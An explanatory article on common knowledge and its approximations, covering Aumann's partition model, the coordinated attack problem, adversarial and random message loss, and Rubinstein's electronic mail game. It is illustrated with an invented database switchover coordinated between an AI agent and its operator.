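# Approximate common knowledge and coordination between AI systems and their operators

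## What common knowledge is

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in 1969, in a book on social conventions. Economists and computer scientists took it up because the best action for each person in a market, or each machine in a network, depends on what the others will do, and therefore on what the others know. Full common knowledge is hard to achieve. "Approximate common knowledge" refers to a family of weaker conditions that may serve some of the same purposes.

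An invented case shows why the repetitions matter. A company is moving its online shop to a new database. An AI agent is to switch the database over while the operator (the person or organisation that deploys, instructs and oversees the agent) diverts customer traffic to the servers that use the new database. If both act, the move succeeds. If only the agent acts, customers go on placing orders through servers that no longer have a live database. If only the operator acts, customers find no products in the shop. The plan makes sense only if the new database holds a sound copy of the data, which the agent checks beforehand.

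Suppose the check succeeds and only the agent has the result. This is private knowledge, and the operator has no reason to touch the traffic. If the operator has also read the result in the log without telling anyone, both parties know that the copy is sound, which is mutual knowledge of order 1. But for all the agent can tell, the operator has not looked and will not act, so switching is still risky. Mutual knowledge of order 2 removes that doubt because everyone knows that everyone knows. The agent now knows that the operator has read the result, but the operator may not know that the agent knows this, and may worry that the agent will hold back as a result. Mutual knowledge of order n repeats "everyone knows that" n times, and at any finite n a similar doubt can remain at the next level. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every order at once.

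In ordinary conversation, nobody would consider a doubt at the ninth level of "I know that you know that I know." We need an exact model to tell whether such doubts can still determine what careful parties should do.

### States and partitions

The standard model of common knowledge is Robert Aumann's, from 1976. Lismont and Mongin (1994), in *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge*, credit Lewis with perhaps the first definition and Aumann with formalizing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Friedell had already given a mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report.

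The model starts with a set of states, each a full description of one way things might be, including who has received which message. Each party has an information partition, which divides the states into cells. Two states are in the same cell if the party would have exactly the same information in both. A party knows a fact at a given state if the fact is true throughout the cell containing that state.

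This definition applies to machines as well as people. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use it for processors in a network. A processor knows whatever is true in every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one. They point out that a processor can "know" things in this sense without being aware of them or computing anything. Saying that an AI agent knows the copy is sound therefore means only that its inputs rule out the alternative. The model is highly idealised. It assumes that parties know every logical consequence of what they know, and that whenever they don't know something, they know that they don't. Lismont and Mongin are reluctant to accept the second assumption in general, since a person may have no attitude at all towards a proposition, such as one about the capital of Vanuatu.

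Four states are enough for the database case. The agent runs the check and sends the message "ready" only if the copy is sound. If the message arrives, the operator sends a confirmation, and the exchange ends there. Either message may fail to arrive.

| State | What happens | The agent's information | The operator's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | The copy is faulty and the agent sends nothing | Check failed | No message |
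| Lost | The copy is sound, but "ready" does not arrive | Check passed, no confirmation | No message |
| Delivered | "Ready" arrives, but the confirmation does not | Check passed, no confirmation | "Ready" received |
| Confirmed | Both messages arrive | Check passed, confirmation received | "Ready" received |

The agent cannot tell Lost from Delivered. The operator cannot tell Faulty from Lost, or Delivered from Confirmed.

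Here φ stands for the fact that the copy is sound. Logicians write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Common knowledge of φ, written Cφ, holds when all of these are true. The calculation takes the levels one at a time.

- φ is true in Lost, Delivered and Confirmed. The agent knows it in all three. The operator knows it only in Delivered and Confirmed, because an operator without a message cannot rule out Faulty. So Eφ holds in Delivered and Confirmed.
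- E²φ requires both parties to know that the state is Delivered or Confirmed. The operator knows this in either state, but an agent without a confirmation cannot rule out Lost. So E²φ holds only in Confirmed.
- E³φ requires both parties to know that the state is Confirmed. The operator never knows this, having no way to tell whether the confirmation arrived. So E³φ holds nowhere.

Cφ therefore holds nowhere either, even in Confirmed, where the copy is sound and every message got through.

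Aumann's formulation gives the same answer faster. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state reachable from the actual one in any number of steps, where each step goes from a state to one that some party cannot distinguish from it. In Confirmed, the operator cannot rule out Delivered. In Delivered, the agent cannot rule out Lost, and in Lost, the operator cannot rule out Faulty, where φ is false. So φ is not common knowledge in Confirmed.

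Anything true in all four states is still common knowledge in all four, such as the fact that the agent never sends "ready" when the check has failed. The model therefore assumes that both parties have common knowledge of the rules of the exchange. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, make the same observation about their own model and about epistemic logic in general. This assumption is easy to forget when applying the theory, but a real operator may well be unsure what rules the agent follows.

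### The fixed point and the induction rule

An infinite list of conditions is an awkward definition, but Lewis did not think anyone had to hold each condition as a separate thought. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* explains that, on his view, the levels form a chain of logical consequences that nobody needs to work through step by step.

Common knowledge also has a finite description, in which φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. In symbols, Cφ is equivalent to E(φ and Cφ). Logicians call this the fixed-point form because Cφ appears on both sides. It looks circular, and it does not define common knowledge on its own, because a contradiction put in place of Cφ also satisfies the equivalence. Nobody can know a contradiction, so both sides are false everywhere. Common knowledge is the weakest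 condition that satisfies the equivalence, meaning that every other solution implies it. Halpern and Moses think this form is closer to how common knowledge arises. People who hear an announcement together enter a single situation, and each of them knows that they are all in it, without having to learn infinitely many facts one after another.

Under the induction rule, if everyone knows both φ and ψ whenever φ is true, then ψ is common knowledge whenever φ is true. This is because when φ is true, everyone knows φ, and so everyone also knows that everyone knows both φ and ψ. The same step can be repeated at each further level.

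"Whenever" means that the premise must hold in every state of the model. If ψ is φ itself, the soundness of the copy, the premise fails in just one state of the message exchange, Lost, where the copy is sound but the operator does not know it. That one failure is enough to block common knowledge even in Confirmed, where both parties know that the state is not Lost. Lost matters there only because of what each party thinks the other might believe about the first party's knowledge.

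### Public events and private messages

Suppose the four states stay the same, but both parties now watch a display together that is green if the copy is sound and red if it is faulty. The operator can then tell Faulty from Lost without any message. Both the operator and the agent therefore know φ in Lost, Delivered and Confirmed, so Eφ holds in exactly the states where φ holds. This satisfies the premise of the induction rule, so φ is common knowledge in all three states, including Lost, where "ready" never arrives. Game theorists call such a fact a public event, meaning that it cannot occur without everyone knowing it. In Aumann's model, a fact is common knowledge only if a public event that implies it has occurred.

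The first message to arrive produced mutual knowledge of order 1, and the second produced order 2. A further message, acknowledging the confirmation, would produce order 3 and add a new state at the end of the chain, from which Faulty would still be reachable. Halpern and Moses note that each delivered message adds at most one level, and they prove that where any message may fail, no number of messages produces common knowledge.

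A well-known puzzle shows that a public announcement can matter even when it tells nobody anything new about the world. In a group of children, some have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy themselves. Suppose two are, Alice and Bob. Each already knew what the father said, since each could see the other. But Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because if her own forehead were clean, Bob would see no mud. After the announcement, both answer "no" to the first question. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have answered "yes", and Bob reasons the same way. Both answer "yes" to the second question. If k children are muddy, they answer "yes" to the kth question.

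Halpern and Moses show that before the announcement, the children had mutual knowledge of order k − 1 but needed order k. Without the announcement, they would have kept answering "no" forever. If the father had told each child the same thing in secret from the others, it would not have helped. Some tasks, like this puzzle, need only a finite order of mutual knowledge, while others, like the simultaneous attack that Halpern and Moses go on to analyse, need every order.

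A public event creates common knowledge only if its publicity is beyond doubt. In the father's case, Halpern and Moses assume it is already common knowledge that the children take in whatever he announces. The display needs a similar assumption. If the operator might have looked away without the agent being able to detect it, Cφ fails in every state, because an operator who looked away and has no message cannot tell sound from faulty, and the agent cannot rule out that the operator looked away. On this analysis, a dashboard that two parties can each open whenever they please is a private source for each of them. Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* describes a long tradition across economics, computer science, linguistics and philosophy which holds that people get near to common knowledge or common belief in ordinary circumstances, such as looking at an object together, though this leaves open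 how near they get.

People can gain common knowledge by being present together. Halpern and Moses describe a second way, taken from the psychologists Clark and Marshall, which is belonging to the same community. Licensed drivers, for example, have common knowledge of what a red light means. The equivalent for machines is information that every processor is certain to have before it joins the system. A switching procedure built into the agent would qualify if both sides knew it was built in.

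By the fixed-point form, common knowledge cannot hold until every party knows that it holds, so all of them must gain it at the same instant. Halpern and Moses compare this with databases spread over several sites. The sites record a new transaction at slightly different moments, and in between there is a "window of vulnerability" in which their histories disagree. They also show that if the parties share a clock, delivery is certain within a fixed delay, and the message states when it was sent, then the sending becomes common knowledge once that delay has passed. If the parties have neither a shared clock nor certainty about how long the message took, the sending never becomes common knowledge.

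### Knowledge and belief

Here "know" implies truth, so nobody can know that the copy is sound if it is faulty. Logicians call this the truth axiom or knowledge axiom. Lismont and Mongin distinguish knowledge from belief by this axiom alone, while admitting that philosophers have grounds to object. Without the axiom, the same endless pattern gives common belief, in which everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on, though the original belief may be false.

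An announcement can produce either common knowledge or merely common belief. In one version of the muddy children puzzle, a cook makes an announcement to messy diners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out that the argument assumes the cook is telling the truth, because otherwise the announcement creates only common belief. Lewis's analysis concerned what people have reason to believe, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because nothing in his account guarantees that the proposition is known or even true.

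The difference between common belief and common knowledge matters in practice in the database case. Suppose a bug turns the display green although the copy is faulty. The agent and operator both trust the display, and each is certain that the other trusts it. They will act together at the agreed moment, and the shop will go down. Common belief is as good as common knowledge for coordinating two parties, but whether their action is a good idea depends on whether the belief is true, and exchanging more confirmations doesn't make it more likely to be true.

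### Coordination games

The remaining ideas come from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a coordination game, each party does best by matching the other's action. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses one with simple payoffs, adapted here to the database example. The first number in each box is the agent's payoff and the second is the operator's. M is the loss from acting alone, which is larger than 1 and usually much larger.

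| If the copy is sound | Operator diverts | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent switches** | 1, 1 | −M, 0 |
| **Agent waits** | 0, −M | 0, 0 |

If the copy is faulty, a party that acts loses M whatever the other party does. The table simplifies by assigning the whole loss from a lone action to the party that acted. In a real company both would lose, but assigning the loss to both would not change the next point.

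An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no party gains by changing its own plan alone. When the copy is sound, there are two equilibria in which each party settles on a definite action: both act, or both wait. If both plan to act, a party who backs out drops from 1 to 0, and if both plan to wait, a party who acts anyway drops from 0 to −M. Both parties do better if they act together, but waiting is just as stable. If the agent assigns probability p to the operator diverting the traffic, its average payoff from switching is p − (1 − p)M, which beats waiting only when p is greater than M/(1 + M). If M is 9, for example, p must be greater than 0.9.

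Even common knowledge that the copy is sound does not settle what the parties will do, because both equilibria remain possible. Each party also needs an expectation about the other's plan. The agent should switch only if it is confident enough that the operator will divert the traffic, and the operator will divert it only if confident enough that the agent will switch, so each must also consider the other's confidence, level by level. Thomas Schelling described this regress with a couple who have lost each other in a department store, each wondering where the other expects to be looked for. Lewis answered that if it is common knowledge that both will follow a particular plan, both have a decisive reason to follow it.

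Knowing a strategy is different from knowing a fact, and Sierra Miranda and Studer have built a logic that distinguishes levels of knowledge about strategies. They illustrate it with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. If Bob knows Alice's strategy, he can draw conclusions about his hidden cards from her move. In the example position, Alice can make her move safely only if she also knows that Bob knows her strategy, because otherwise she cannot count on him to draw those conclusions.

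Lewis's condition is sufficient, but it may not be necessary. Morris and Shin distinguish strategic agents, which do what is best by their own aims at the moment of acting, from agents that can be relied on to follow rules they were given beforehand. For agents that follow rules, a designer can choose the pair of rules that does best on average, such as "switch if the check passes" and "divert the traffic if the message arrives", and accept that a message will occasionally be lost. Morris and Shin conclude that approximate coordination is then relatively easy. Strategic agents reconsider at every point, and one that has received no confirmation may well decide that following its rule has become too risky. An AI system might resemble either kind, depending on how its developers trained it and what its operator has told it to optimise.

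These calculations need probabilities, and game theorists usually assume a common prior, meaning that all parties start with the same probability distribution over the states before they receive private information. If the prior made all four states in the database case equally likely, an operator who had just received "ready" would rule out Faulty and Lost and assign a probability of one half to each of Delivered and Confirmed. Defenders of the assumption argue that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry records the obvious reply that this merely restates the assumption. A common prior is a strong assumption to make about a person and a trained model, because they formed their expectations in very different ways.

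## The coordinated attack problem: why unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge

Two divisions of an army hold hilltops overlooking a valley where the enemy waits. If the enemy is unprepared and both divisions attack at dawn, they win. If the enemy is prepared, or if only one division attacks, the attack ends in defeat. Only General A has an accurate report of whether the enemy is prepared. He and General B can communicate only by messenger, and a messenger may get lost or be captured. Tonight the enemy is unprepared and every messenger arrives safely. How many messages do the generals need before they can attack?

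No number of unreliable messages is enough to create common knowledge. The computer scientist Jim Gray gave the coordinated attack problem its standard form in 1978, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. The invented database case has the same structure, with the agent, which knows whether the copy is sound, in General A's position and the operator in General B's.

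A solution would consist of a rule for sending messages and a rule for attacking. Morris and Shin state exactly what the two rules together must achieve:

1. Nobody ever attacks when the enemy is prepared.
2. Neither division ever attacks alone.
3. Both divisions attack together on at least some occasions.

Any two of these conditions are easy to satisfy. Without the first, both generals could attack every dawn and never send a message. Without the second, B could attack whenever A's message arrives, and A could attack whether or not it arrives. Without the third, both could stay in camp forever. In the version that Halpern and Moses use, the enemy's readiness doesn't matter, but the generals start the night with no plan to attack. In both versions, at least one message has to arrive before B has any reason to attack.

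### Removing the last message

If the generals confirm every message, as in the database case, one of them is always waiting for another reply. This shows only that one procedure fails, but a proof has to cover every procedure. Halpern and Moses give a short proof that works backwards from the last message to arrive. Their proof is given below, adapted to the three demands.

Suppose some procedure meets all three. Then on some night both generals attack. Only finitely many messages can arrive before dawn, say n.

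1. Compare that night with another that is identical until the nth message, which now fails to arrive, as does every message after it. The sender of the nth message has the same information on both nights, and therefore attacks on both.
2. Nobody ever attacks alone, so the other general must attack on the second night as well. Both generals now attack after only n − 1 messages have arrived.
3. The same step removes the next message, and the next, until both generals attack on a night when no message arrives at all.
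4. On that night B has heard nothing. B would also have heard nothing if the enemy had been prepared and no message had arrived, so B attacks then too. This breaks the first demand.

The argument uses no probabilities, so its conclusion holds even if the chance of losing a messenger is one in a billion, provided that every messenger might fail.

### The proof through knowledge

Halpern and Moses also give a proof that better explains the result. They first show that a joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and then that messages which may fail to arrive cannot create that knowledge.

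The first half uses the induction rule. Let ψ be the fact that both generals are attacking. Suppose each general follows a fixed rule, and the rules never lead one general to attack alone. If A is attacking, A's rule has A attack in every situation where A would have the same information. B also attacks in each of those situations, because neither general ever attacks alone. So A knows ψ, and B knows it for the same reason. Everyone therefore knows ψ whenever it is true, and the induction rule makes ψ common knowledge.

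The second half of the argument needs two assumptions about the messengers. At any point, it is possible that no further message will ever arrive, and a general who has heard nothing for a while cannot rule out that the other has heard nothing in that time either. Suppose some messages arrive one night. The sender of the last one cannot distinguish this night from one on which that message was lost. If something is common knowledge on either night, the sender knows that it is, and because the sender cannot tell the two nights apart, it must be common knowledge on both. Repeating this step removes the messages one at a time until none arrive. Whatever is common knowledge at a given hour after any number of messages would therefore also be common knowledge at that hour on a silent night. Nobody attacks on a silent night, so the attack is not common knowledge on that night or any other.

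The theorem still allows some new common knowledge. If both generals can see the same perfectly accurate clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, with or without messengers, but B cannot learn about the enemy from the clock.

This second proof also shows why confirmations cannot solve the problem, however many arrive. A guaranteed joint attack requires every order of mutual knowledge, whereas solving the muddy children's puzzle does not.

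Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, finds it absurd to call the generals sensible for staying in camp. He imagines them explaining to their queen that seventeen messages were too few. In his analysis, each general attacks only if he believes the other will, and a general who attacks believes that he is attacking. Lederman proves that if the generals also have common belief that they both meet these conditions, they attack only if they have common belief that they will. He would give up the assumption of common belief that both generals are rational, meaning that each attacks only if he believes the other will. The theorem no longer holds if this common belief is replaced with mutual belief of any finite order.

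Lederman's counterexample is a chain of possible situations. Near one end, a general attacks without believing that the other will. Further along, both generals attack and each rightly expects the other to, although one suspects that the other might have doubts. This is a plausible picture of how people manage to act together. But the chain still contains a situation in which one general attacks alone, so the generals do not meet the second demand. His solution therefore lacks the kind of guarantee that the impossibility theorem is about.

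### When messages always arrive but the delay is uncertain

Perfectly reliable messengers would not be enough to create common knowledge either. Halpern and Moses describe two processors, R2 and D2, on a link that never loses a message. Each message arrives either at once or after a fixed delay, say exactly one second, and both processors know this. R2 sends D2 a message without a timestamp.

D2 knows the message's content as soon as it arrives. R2 cannot tell whether delivery took a second or no time at all, so R2 can be sure that D2 knows only one second after sending. D2 can follow this reasoning but cannot tell how long delivery took either, so D2 must wait one second after receiving the message to be sure that R2 knows that D2 knows. Since the message may have taken a second to arrive, R2 can be sure that D2 has reached this conclusion only two seconds after sending. Each further "R2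 knows that D2 knows" takes another second. After an hour they have 3,600 of these levels, but they will never have all of them.

Uncertainty about the delay, however small, is the obstacle, not the slowness of the link. Halpern and Moses prove that if there is any imprecision about when each processor starts and how long messages take, no new common knowledge can arise. Real systems always have some such imprecision, and so do people. The muddy children will not all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge.

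Databases do commit transactions and people do make agreements, so something in this reasoning must be too strict for ordinary purposes. Halpern and Moses answer, first, that it can be safe to act as if common knowledge held. They call a set of beliefs internally consistent if nobody inside the system will ever receive information that contradicts it. If the children never find out that one of them understood the announcement a split second late, treating the announcement as common knowledge will do them no harm. Second, most tasks do not require everyone to act at exactly the same instant.

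### Weaker notions and what they permit

Common knowledge within a time bound replaces "everyone knows now" with "everyone knows at some point in the same short interval", written E^d φ for a fact φ and an interval of length d. Common knowledge of φ within the bound is the weakest condition X that is equivalent to E^d (φ and X). This is the fixed-point form of common knowledge with E^d in place of E. R2 and D2 have this kind of common knowledge, with a bound of one second, as soon as R2 sends the message.

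Eventual common knowledge drops the limit on time. Each party has to know the fact at some point, and also know that it is eventually common knowledge. Halpern and Moses also define a timestamped version, in which each party knows the fact when its own clock shows a given time. This version suits procedures that run in numbered phases, because the phase number can serve as the clock.

| Notion | Coordination it permits | Communication that can produce it |
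|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Everyone acts at the same instant | Certain delivery by a known time, with a perfectly shared clock |
| Within a time bound | Everyone acts within a fixed interval | Certain delivery to everyone, with arrivals no further apart than the bound |
| Timestamped | Each party acts when its own clock shows the agreed time | Certain delivery before any clock shows that time |
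| Eventual | Everyone acts sooner or later | Certain delivery, with no limit on the delay |

In the database case, suppose the shop can tolerate thirty seconds of mismatch between the traffic and the live database. Common knowledge within thirty seconds is then enough for the switch, but eventual common knowledge is not, because the operator might divert the traffic a day after the agent switches. Halpern and Moses prove that messages which are certain to arrive, but may take any length of time, can produce eventual common knowledge but never common knowledge within a fixed time.

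None of this solves the generals' problem. Suppose they give up on dawn and require only that if one of them attacks, the other will eventually attack too. Halpern and Moses prove that under any procedure with this guarantee, neither general ever attacks. An attack would require eventual common knowledge that at least one general had begun, and messages that may fail cannot create that knowledge if it would be absent when no messages arrived. Even if the generals exchanged confirmations forever and every one arrived, they would sooner or later reach each finite order of mutual knowledge that A wants to attack, but never eventual common knowledge of it.

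A failure of communication, however, can become common knowledge within a time bound. Halpern and Moses give an example in which R2 and D2 have synchronised clocks and an unreliable link. Both send "OK" at time 0. At each later tick, each sends another "OK" only if every previous one from the other side has arrived on schedule. If one of R2's messages doesn't arrive on schedule, D2 notices and sends nothing at the next tick. R2 then receives no message and stops too. Both learn that communication has failed within one tick of each other.

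This does not contradict the theorem, which rules out only coordinated actions that would not happen if no messages arrived. Two parties can be guaranteed to stop within a tick of each other if both follow a rule to stop when they receive no message, even though an unreliable link cannot guarantee that they start something together if silence means "don't start".

### Common knowledge at different moments

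Halpern and Moses kept the definition of common knowledge and added weaker notions. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, change the definition itself. They find it strange to say that people who have just shaken hands on a deal or finished a video call lack common knowledge of what they said, merely because signals reach each brain or screen at slightly different times. In their view, the requirement that everyone learn a fact at the same instant was an unintended result of borrowing a definition from settings where knowledge does not change.

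Their definition is based on what each party knows when a particular event happens to that party, such as sending or receiving a message. The message's content is common knowledge if the sender knows, when sending it, that the recipient will know, when receiving it, that the sender knew when sending it, and so on without end. This is equivalent to the old definition if knowledge does not change over time, but if it does, the two parties no longer have to reach common knowledge simultaneously.

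The events also don't have to be close together in time. Suppose a carrier pigeon is certain to arrive and takes between seven and eight hours to reach another city. Under the new definition, its note is common knowledge between the sender at departure and the recipient at arrival. The important property is what Gonczarowski and Moses call co-occurrence, which means that in every possible course of events, either both events happen or neither does. They use it to state a necessary and sufficient condition for common knowledge in their sense.

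They test the definition on two generals who must each begin preparing at least an hour before an attack at sundown. Around noon, one of them learns whether conditions will be favourable and sends an emissary to the other, who is certain to receive the message but may wait one to two hours for it. Neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense does not arise before sundown, so generals who waited for it would miss their chance. But if the first general starts preparing when the emissary leaves, and the second when the emissary arrives, both will be ready, and neither would gain by doing otherwise.

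Gonczarowski and Moses admit that nobody needs a theory of knowledge to find that plan, but their condition also applies when we don't know how the generals communicate. Suppose that a failed attack, an attack in bad conditions and preparations that lead to nothing are all infinitely bad. Then, for a large class of ways of communicating, an equilibrium with a joint attack exists exactly when there are two events, one for each general, such that as they happen the generals have common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions will be favourable and that both events come at least an hour before sundown.

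The new definition therefore solves the problem of uncertain delay, as long as the action can wait that long. It doesn't help the generals in the original problem, whose messages might never arrive. Their emissary might die on the road, so sending and receiving don't always co-occur.

### An adversary who chooses which messages to destroy

Even if no procedure can guarantee agreement, one might make disagreement rare. In 1992 Varghese and Lynch studied generals who can make random choices, and Lynch later presented the result in her textbook *Distributed Algorithms*. Each general starts with a 1 (ready to attack) or a 0 (not ready). In each of R rounds, every general sends a message to every other. An adversary who knows the procedure but cannot see the random choices picks the starting values and decides which messages to destroy. Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020)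 calls such an adversary "oblivious".

The generals must always follow two rules. If anyone starts with a 0, nobody attacks. If everyone starts with a 1 and every message arrives, everyone attacks. In all other cases each general may attack or not, and the aim is to minimize the probability that they act differently.

In Varghese and Lynch's procedure, each general tracks a level, which starts at 0 and rises to 1 when the general has heard from all the others. After that, it is one more than the lowest level the general knows the others have reached. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that these levels measure depth of knowledge exactly. At level 1 a general knows all the starting values, at level 2 the general knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Before the first round, one general secretly picks a random whole number from 1 to R, called the key, and includes it in every message. After the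 last round, a general who knows that everyone started with a 1 attacks if their level is at least as high as the key.

Suppose two generals are both ready to attack and have ten rounds of messages. The adversary lets the first five rounds through, then destroys the message to B in round six and every later message. A finishes at level 6 and B at level 5. Both attack if the key is 5 or less, and both wait if it is 7 or more. They act differently only if the key is exactly 6, which has a probability of 10%. The final levels never differ by more than one, so an adversary who cannot see the key has at most one chance in R of causing a lone attack. An adversary who could see the key would cause one every time.

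Varghese and Lynch proved that no procedure could reduce the risk below 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this lower bound to 1/R, which the procedure achieves, so 1/R is the lowest possible risk under these rules. Their proof also relies on situations that one general cannot tell apart. For any given pattern of destroyed messages, the two generals' probabilities of attacking differ by at most q, the highest probability of disagreement that the adversary can cause.

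- Both generals are ready, but no messages arrive. B attacks with probability 0, because A might have started with a 0.
- Now let only the round-one message to A through. B has the same information as before and still attacks with probability 0, so A attacks with probability at most q.
- Let the round-one message to B through as well. A notices no difference, so A's probability is still at most q.
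- Repeat this for round two with the roles reversed, delivering B's message first. B's probability is now at most 2q.

Each further round adds at most q to the probability, so after R complete rounds it is at most R × q. The second rule requires it to be 1, so q is at least 1/R. With ten rounds that is 10%, compared with about 9.1% under the older bound. The exact figure depends on the rule that a single 0 forces everyone to wait. If only unanimous 0s forced everyone to wait, B might attack with a probability of up to q before any message arrived, and the same argument would give 1/(R + 1).

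Against this adversary, reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 1,000. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also examine a model in which at least one message gets through in every round. Their lower bound on the risk then shrinks in proportion to 1/3^R, but they do not show that any procedure reaches it. In *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem*, Godard and Perdereau (2021) consider generals who need certainty, and work out which patterns of message loss prevent coordination when at most one of the two messages in each round is lost.

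### Random loss

Most lost messages are lost by accident, not because an enemy chose the worst possible moment. Suppose each message fails independently with probability ε, and both generals reliably follow their orders. Morris and Shin show that a single message is then nearly enough to coordinate the attack. A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and B attacks if A's message arrives. When the enemy is unprepared, the two attack together with probability 1 − ε.

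They compare this plan with two others. The generals get a payoff of 1 from a joint attack on an unprepared enemy and −M from any failed attack, and the enemy is prepared with probability δ. The last column shows an invented example with M = 9, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, in which perfect communication would give an expected payoff of 0.8.

| Orders | Average payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks if the enemy is unprepared; B always attacks | 1 − (M + 1)δ | −1 |
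| A attacks if the enemy is unprepared; B attacks if a message arrives | (1 − δ)(1 − (M + 1)ε) | 0.72 |
| Each general attacks only after receiving a message | (1 − δ)(1 − ε)(1 − (M + 1)ε) | 0.713 |

The last plan does slightly worse than the second, even though A waits for a confirmation before attacking. Under the second plan, A attacks alone if the first message fails. Waiting for the confirmation mostly shifts this risk to B, who attacks alone if the confirmation fails. It also adds nights on which nobody attacks a vulnerable enemy. Morris and Shin find that the second plan beats every alternative when ε is small enough.

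Repetition also works far better against accidents than against an adversary. If A sends three messengers and each fails independently one time in a hundred, all three fail one time in a million. Against Varghese and Lynch's adversary, that level of safety would take a million rounds. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a network outage that destroys one copy of a message will probably destroy the next two as well, which brings the risk much closer to that of losing a single message. Known probabilities can also help with delay. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) studies a task in which parties must respond in a fixed order, and finds that they can do significantly better when delays follow a known probability distribution than when delays are unbounded.

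Morris and Shin's plan does not require common knowledge or any close approximation to it, but it fails if A is a strategic agent who refuses to attack without a reply.

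## The electronic mail game: why many confirmations may not help rational players

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the electronic mail game in 1989. Its players are strategic agents who know exactly how often messages fail and are willing to risk acting alone if the average payoff is high enough. Rubinstein proved that they still never take that risk, however many confirmations they have exchanged.

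### The game

*Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) presents the game as a story about two generals. The enemy is equally likely to be prepared or unprepared, and only General A knows which. If the enemy is unprepared, A's computer sends an email to B's computer. B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email is lost with probability ε, independently of the others. The generals cannot influence the exchange. When it ends, each sees how many emails his own computer has sent, then decides whether to attack or stay in camp.

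As in the database case with M = 2, a general gets a payoff of 1 for a joint attack on an unprepared enemy, −2 for any other attack and 0 for staying in camp. He should therefore attack only if he thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that the enemy is unprepared and the other general will also attack.

Under Rubinstein's slightly different payoffs, the players lose nothing if both take the risky action in the wrong situation, so a second equilibrium exists in which they always take it and ignore the emails. Lederman uses the payoffs given here because they remove that equilibrium and so strengthen the result. He also sets ε at 1/10, which gives the following probabilities.

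| Emails sent by A and B | What happened | Prior probability | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | The enemy is prepared | 0.5 | 1 | 10/11 |
| 1 and 0 | A's first email got lost | 0.05 | 10/19 | 1/11 |
| 1 and 1 | B's first email got lost | 0.045 | 9/19 | 10/19 |
| 2 and 1 | A's second email got lost | 0.0405 | 10/19 | 9/19 |
| 2 and 2 | B's second email got lost | 0.03645 | 9/19 | 10/19 |

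The last two columns show the probability each general assigns to a state when that state is the actual one. For example, if A's computer has sent one email and received no reply, A cannot tell whether his email got lost or B's reply did. The prior probabilities of these two states are 0.05 and 0.045, so A assigns them probabilities of 10/19 and 9/19.

A general who gets no reply always thinks it more likely that his own last email got lost than that the reply did, because a reply can get lost only if his email arrived. This is true however reliable the emails are. If ε were one in a million, the probability that his own email got lost would still be slightly more than 1/2.

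### The induction

The proof takes the generals' possible situations in order.

1. A's computer has sent nothing. A knows that the enemy is prepared, so he stays.
2. B's computer has sent nothing. B gives probability 10/11 to a prepared enemy and 1/11 to a lost email. Even if A would attack in the second case, B's average payoff from attacking would be −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11 = −19/11, or about −1.7. B stays.
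3. A's computer has sent one email. With probability 10/19 it got lost, in which case B's computer has sent nothing and B stays. Even if B would attack after receiving it, A's average payoff from attacking would be −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = −11/19, or about −0.6. A stays, although he is certain that the enemy is unprepared.
4. B's computer has sent one email. With probability 10/19 it got lost, in which case A has had no reply to his first email and stays. The sum is the same as A's, and so is the decision.

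Every later step repeats this calculation. A general whose computer has just sent its nth email gives probability 10/19 to that email having been lost. If it was lost, the other general stays, as the previous step showed. Attacking is therefore worth at most −11/19, so neither general ever attacks.

The exact numbers matter little. If z is the probability that the last email got lost, attacking is worth at most 1 − 3z, which is below −1/2 because z is always more than 1/2. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) reach the same conclusion in *Rubinstein's Proof*, with a prior probability of 0.51 that the risky action is wrong, a gain of 2 and a penalty of 4. The argument does require the penalty to be greater than (1 − ε) times the gain from acting together, which is always true when M is larger than 1.

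B's first doubt is about the enemy, but all the later ones are about the other general, and they persist after both generals know that the enemy is unprepared.

### What the generals know

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, explains that when A's computer has sent two emails, A knows that the enemy is unprepared and that B knows it. But A does not know that B knows that A knows that B knows it, because his second email, which confirmed B's reply, may not have arrived.

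When ε is 1/10 and the enemy is unprepared, an average of nine emails arrive, which gives the generals mutual knowledge of about order nine. When ε is one in a million, the average order is about a million. Rubinstein called this "almost common knowledge", yet the generals behave exactly as they would if no email had arrived. If they had full common knowledge that the enemy was unprepared, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

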